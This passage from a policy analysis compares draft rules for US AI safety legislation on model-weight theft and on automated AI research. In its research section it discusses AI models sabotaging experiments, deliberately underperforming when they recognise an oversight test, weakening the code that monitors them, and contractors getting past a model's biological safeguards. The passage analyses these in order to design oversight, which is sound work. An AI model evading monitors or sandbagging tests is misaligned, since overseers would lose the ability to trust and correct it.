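The sponsors' positions on state law have changed quickly. The July FRONTIER Act would have barred states from imposing new duties on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports, and its summary named the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. Representative Scott Peters, a California Democrat, supported the bill as an alternative to a patchwork of state rules. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objected to the limits on state law and to the lack of any way for whistleblowers to report violations.

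By December, none of the three main bills overrode stronger state laws. Jacobs calls the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026), and Maloy, who represents Utah, says it leaves room for her state's own safeguards. Anthropic's draft would override some state laws, but the company told critics it would rewrite the wording, which it called "not precise enough".

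If federal law sets only a minimum, California can try binding standards while Congress relies on company plans, and other states can see whether the standards work. Developers could face several overlapping audits, but governments could reduce the duplication by accepting one audit for several laws.

### Which disputes are about form

A dispute is about stringency if the two sides could settle it by changing a number or a word such as "imminent", and about form if they disagree about whether an inspector should check a plan, a precaution or a result. Several of the disputes are about neither stringency nor form.

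| Dispute | What it concerns |
|---|---|
| Company plans or government-set standards | Form, if the standards require particular precautions or results; otherwise who decides |
| How likely and how imminent a disaster must be before the government can block a model | Stringency |
| Approval before release or orders afterwards | Who has to prove their case, which affects stringency |
| A working shutdown or a specified shutdown mechanism | Form |
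| Government evaluators or private verifiers | Who checks |
| Whether states can go further | Which government decides |

A bill's form is a poor guide to how strict it is. Trahan's bill could become much stricter and remain management-based, for example if it required every framework to forbid using a model without adequate safeguards. The SAFE AI Act could be lenient if the officials who write its standards require little more than companies already do.

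## Two requirements drafted in each form

The clauses below show how officials writing standards under the SAFE AI Act might use each form of rule for two hazards: theft of a model's weights, and AI research done by AI without adequate human oversight. They are illustrations, not text from any law or bill, and the numbers are invented. "Covered" developers and models are those the law applies to.

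### Theft of model weights

Someone who copies a model's weights can run the model without the developer's filters or monitoring, and the developer can't switch it off. The usual scale for defences against this comes from a 2024 RAND report, *Securing AI Model Weights*, by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues. It has five security levels:

| Level | Attackers the defences can probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
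| SL2 | Professional criminals looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by the most capable state hackers |
| SL5 | Those same hackers when the theft is a top priority |

According to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the security company Irregular, the report identifies 38 routes an attacker could take. Irregular's chief executive co-wrote the report.

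In December 2026, the Financial Times reported that security reviews had put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) summarises the story and Anthropic's objection that RAND had no access to its internal systems. But in its own risk report in August, Anthropic had said that its current safeguards were not designed to stop sophisticated insiders or state hackers using previously unknown software flaws, and that no frontier developer met that standard of protection.

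> *Illustration of a prescriptive rule:* A covered developer must store complete copies of a covered model's weights only on machines listed in a register that it keeps for the regulator. Two authorised employees must approve each transfer of weights to another machine. The developer must allow no more than 20 gigabytes of data a day to leave each site that holds weights, and must keep access logs for two years.

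An inspector could compare the register with the machines on the network, ask an employee to try moving a dummy file without a second approval, and read the traffic meter. The cap helps because model weights are large. A model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, fills 1,000 gigabytes, so a thief who used a site's entire allowance would need 50 days to copy it out. The cap still allows about ten million text answers a day, at two kilobytes each.

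A company could comply without being much safer if tired colleagues approved every request. The clause also covers only complete copies, so an engineer could keep half the weights on one unregistered machine and half on another. And it does nothing about people who misuse a model without taking its weights. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how a few contractors exploited a flaw to get an access key. For about two weeks, the key gave access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview without its biological safeguards, though nobody took the weights.

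Smaller models would make the cap ineffective. If developers could fit the same abilities into 100 gigabytes, a thief would need only five days to steal them, so the cap should be set in a regulation that an agency can update. The drafter should also avoid naming an encryption method. According to Faisal, America's National Security Agency (NSA) warned on 2 December that recent discoveries by AI companies threaten existing cryptographic systems.

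Compliance would require an inventory, some network equipment and a small team. If staff moved weights 50 times a day and two people each spent five minutes on every request, approvals would take about eight hours of staff time a day. Delays to research could be a greater burden. Mehta notes in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* that isolating systems and restricting employees' access could slow the development of new models.

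> *Illustration of a performance standard:* Once a year, and after any major change to its systems, a covered developer must show that attackers chosen by the regulator cannot steal a decoy file the size of its largest model's weights. The attackers must have the skills of a cybercrime syndicate, 2,000 hours to work and the access of an ordinary employee. The developer fails if more than 1% of the file leaves its systems.

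This test corresponds roughly to SL3. It would take five specialists ten weeks and, at $300 an hour each, cost $600,000, which a frontier developer can easily afford. Fixing what the attackers found could cost far more. The inspector would check that the decoy had the same protection as the real weights and that the security staff didn't know when the attack would come. Otherwise, the company could pass by guarding the decoy better than the real weights.

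Even an honest pass is limited evidence. A 2,000-hour test allows about 53 hours for each of RAND's 38 routes if the time is divided evenly. The testers also can't do everything a hostile state might, such as threatening an engineer's family or tampering with chips at a supplier's factory. Passing the test would therefore fall well short of showing that SL5 had been met.

AI could make the 2,000-hour figure meaningless, because a criminal group with good AI agents might fit ten weeks of specialist work into a few days. Rao (2026), in *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT*, describes a successful break-in during a bug-hunting programme. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, expects AI models to strengthen less well-resourced attackers in particular. The clause should therefore let testers use the best AI tools that criminals could get, and the regulator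 should revise the required effort every year.

> *Illustration of a management-based rule:* A covered developer must identify every way an outsider, employee or AI system could steal a covered model's weights, including through suppliers and physical access. It must record and justify the level of attacker it aims to stop, and adopt measures that meet that level. It must test the measures twice a year, correct failures within 30 days, and send the regulator its plan and test results.

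An inspector could start by comparing the plan with RAND's 38 routes, but would find it harder to judge whether the company had aimed high enough. A developer could leave state hackers out of scope, as Anthropic did in August, and still comply if it gave a plausible reason. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found provisions on weight security in 11 companies' policies, so most leading developers already have something to submit. According to the blog ailabwatch, however, such plans contain too little detail to be credible.

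A measure can also cover less than its name suggests. According to ai.rud.is (2026), a security blog, Anthropic acknowledged in its August report that its offline monitoring, which looks for problems after the event, did not cover all employees or all use of sensitive computing clusters. An inspector who saw only the word "monitoring" in a plan would miss these gaps.

The clause doesn't depend on any particular technology, but it would matter less if thieves no longer needed the weights. American security agencies say six China-based companies used large-scale distillation to copy abilities from American models, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Research methods can leak too. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) identifies 44 routes for stealing them and notes that a brief conversation can convey some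 insights. All three theft clauses have this gap, but it is easiest to close in the management-based one, by adding "or the means of reproducing the model" after "weights".

A security team could write the plan in a few months, but carrying it out could take years if the target is high. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) aim for 2028 or 2029 and stress that companies need to plan facilities, hardware and staffing well in advance.

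For theft, the best combination would probably make the register, approvals and data cap a fixed minimum, and use the decoy attack to check whether they work. The management plan would cover the routes these measures miss, such as suppliers. But the regulator, not the company, should decide which attackers the plan must stop. The regulator might require SL3 now and SL4 by a set date, and forbid a developer that missed the date from training more capable models until it reached SL4. Requiring SL5 immediately would amount to a ban on frontier development, because no developer has reached it.

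### AI research without adequate oversight

The level of security a developer needs depends partly on how much of its research AI can do. Google DeepMind's framework, as ailabwatch describes it, recommends roughly SL4 once AI research happens mostly without human involvement. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* warns that developers will probably automate research to a worrying degree before anyone reaches SL5.

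Automated research could also be dangerous even if nobody steals anything. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines an "oversight gap" as the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets. AI could widen the gap by producing more work than people can check, making mistakes that are hard to notice, or sabotaging experiments. But it could also narrow the gap, because agents leave detailed logs and companies can monitor them constantly, which human employees would not accept. A ban on automated research might therefore remove some of the best tools for overseeing AI research.

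#### How much AI does already

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed tracking how much research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how companies allocate computing power. 吕 (2026) reports the company's own figures in *Anthropic公开AI研发自动化数据，透明化压力给到OpenAI等竞品*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. In August, AI led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means a person sets a broad goal and supervises while AI does most of the work. None of the measured work was fully autonomous.

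OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every human workday by mid-August. But people had stepped in at least once in over half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

METR spent 11 weeks examining the effect at Anthropic and estimated that the company's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Outsiders can't fully check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, as METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

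These figures show rapid automation, but not that oversight has become inadequate. Chan and colleagues propose 14 indicators that could help to answer that question, including these:

| Indicator | What it could reveal | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Scores on AI research tasks | Whether AI could do the work | Real research is messier than the tests, and models soon reach the top score |
| Share of planted sabotage that the company catches | Whether its oversight works | Testers need a realistic copy of its research systems |
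| Defects in AI-generated work | How many errors get past reviewers | Somebody has to track the work and find the defects later |
| How researchers spend their time | Whether people still check what AI does | Time-tracking software raises privacy concerns |
| Attempts by AI to subvert research | Whether the need for oversight is growing | The company has to define and detect them |
| Actions AI may take without approval | How much authority people have handed over | Teams have to keep the list up to date |

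Nobody has settled what level of these indicators is too high. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) notes that Anthropic has published several such metrics without proposing thresholds that would trigger limits.

#### The clauses

> *Illustration of a prescriptive rule:* An AI agent may not start a training run above 10²⁴ operations, change the code that monitors AI agents, or alter a model's training objectives until a named employee has read a written summary and approved the action. The developer must record the employee's name, the time spent and the reasons. No employee may approve more than 20 such actions a day.

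An inspector could read the permission settings and have a test agent attempt a forbidden action. The daily limit gives a reviewer about 24 minutes per decision in an eight-hour day. The list of actions has to be short, because Anthropic's agents made more than a billion decisions in August. Checking them all at one minute each would have taken about 95,000 full-time reviewers.

Approval can easily become a formality, especially if AI also writes the summary. Human code review had become a bottleneck at Anthropic by June, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, so reviewers would be under pressure to hurry.

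The developer might also move its work to something the clause doesn't cover. In August, OpenAI placed extra security restrictions on its Astra model. The computing power it used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59% in the following week, but growth in other models' use offset about 85% of the decline. The restrictions concerned only Astra, so this wasn't evasion, but it shows how quickly a developer can put computing power to another use.

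The clause would stop working if important advances no longer needed large training runs, or if people could no longer follow the research. Chan and colleagues mention that results might rely on novel mathematics. A regulator could check for the second problem by asking approvers to explain, without AI help, what they had approved and why.

Compliance is fairly cheap. A developer with 100 covered actions a day would need at least five approvers, plus a night shift to keep agents from waiting until morning.

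> *Illustration of a performance standard:* A covered developer must show each quarter that its oversight catches at least 95% of 300 sabotage attempts in a sealed copy of its research systems. Independent testers must design the attempts and direct the developer's most capable internal model to carry them out. The developer must also show that its models are improving no more than twice as fast as in 2025.

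For the sabotage test, an inspector would check that the copy matched the real systems and repeat some of the attempts. At a 95% catch rate, a model that made 14 independent attempts would have about an even chance of getting at least one through. The company could also train its monitors to recognise the kinds of sabotage testers had used before. And a model that recognised the test might deliberately sabotage clumsily, which would make the oversight look better than it was.

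The speed limit is much weaker. Estimates for one company run from 1.1 to 2.9, so a developer could often find an analysis that put its speedup below two. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version of the document called it plausible that the company had exceeded that factor, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

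Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has suggested that companies adopt limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a base model predicts text. Companies would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes shared measures but points out that pretraining loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn skills such as solving science problems. A company could therefore stay within a loss limit while putting more effort into that stage.

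Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities AI needs for research are getting harder to measure. This is also a problem for the SAFE AI Act's limits on capability growth.

Chan and colleagues rate the feasibility of sabotage tests as low to moderate, mainly because a realistic copy of a company's research systems is hard to build. If each attempt took a tester four hours, the testing itself would occupy two or three people full-time.

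> *Illustration of a management-based rule:* A covered developer must assess each quarter how automated research could escape human control. It must report how much of the research AI leads, which actions AI may take without approval, and every known AI attempt to subvert the research. It must set in advance the levels at which it will add oversight or stop, and act when it reaches them. The regulator may reject those levels.

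An inspector would take a random sample of projects and judge independently whether AI had led them, since Anthropic concedes the boundary is subjective. The inspector should also interview researchers privately and compare reported incidents with monitoring logs. A company that barely looked for problems would have few to report, as with California's incident deadline.

A company could also report indicators that are easy to collect but mean little, such as the amount of code. METR (2026) suggests that AI may use more than twice as much code as a person for the same function, and that much of the extra code may have little value.

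The power to reject a company's levels matters because the company's judgement may rest on thin evidence. Anthropic argued in February that the catastrophic risk from automated research was very low. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) found that the company's report did not adequately support this conclusion. According to the review, the case relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees because the available tests had become too easy for the models.

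This clause would fail if AI progress were very fast. A regulator receiving quarterly reports would have seen only two updates during the whole rise in AI-led work at Anthropic. The clause would also fail if AI did most of the assessment, because the people signing it might not understand the evidence.

Chan and colleagues consider headcount, computing use and spending fairly easy to report, while tracking defects takes the most work. Outside checks need more people. A team of four spending 11 weeks at each of five developers twice a year would take 440 person-weeks, or the work of about ten full-time staff.

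#### Why the answer differs from theft

For automated research, the main requirement should probably be the management-based one, with trigger levels that the regulator has approved. The rule on approvals should apply from the start, because letting agents weaken their own monitoring is dangerous under almost any theory of how harm could occur. Developers should also run the sabotage test and report the results. The test should have no pass mark, but a falling catch rate could trigger tighter permissions. The regulator needs to see all the evidence unredacted, even if the public can't.

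A rule against stealing model weights can be stricter than a rule on automated AI research because its goal is clear. The weights should not leave the developer's systems, and a test can show whether decoy weights did. People disagree about how much automated research is safe, and less automation is not always safer. *When AI Builds AI*, published in January 2026 by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that existing evidence is insufficient for measuring or forecasting the progress of automated research. It also warns that extreme acceleration may be difficult to detect or rule out in advance, which is a good reason not to rely on reporting alone.

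Several findings would change these choices:

| Hazard | New fact | Change to the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Theft | Intelligence agencies agree to run the test attacks | Set a pass mark at SL4 |
| Theft | Distillation can cheaply reproduce most of a model's ability | Put more effort into detecting suspicious customers |
| Theft | Special chips can make stolen weights useless on other machines | Require the chips and shorten the management plan |
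| Automated research | One indicator reliably predicts oversight failures at several companies | Set a pass mark for that indicator |
| Automated research | Investigators trace a serious incident to one kind of permission | Ban that permission |
| Automated research | Approvers can no longer explain the work they approve | Stop that work until they can |
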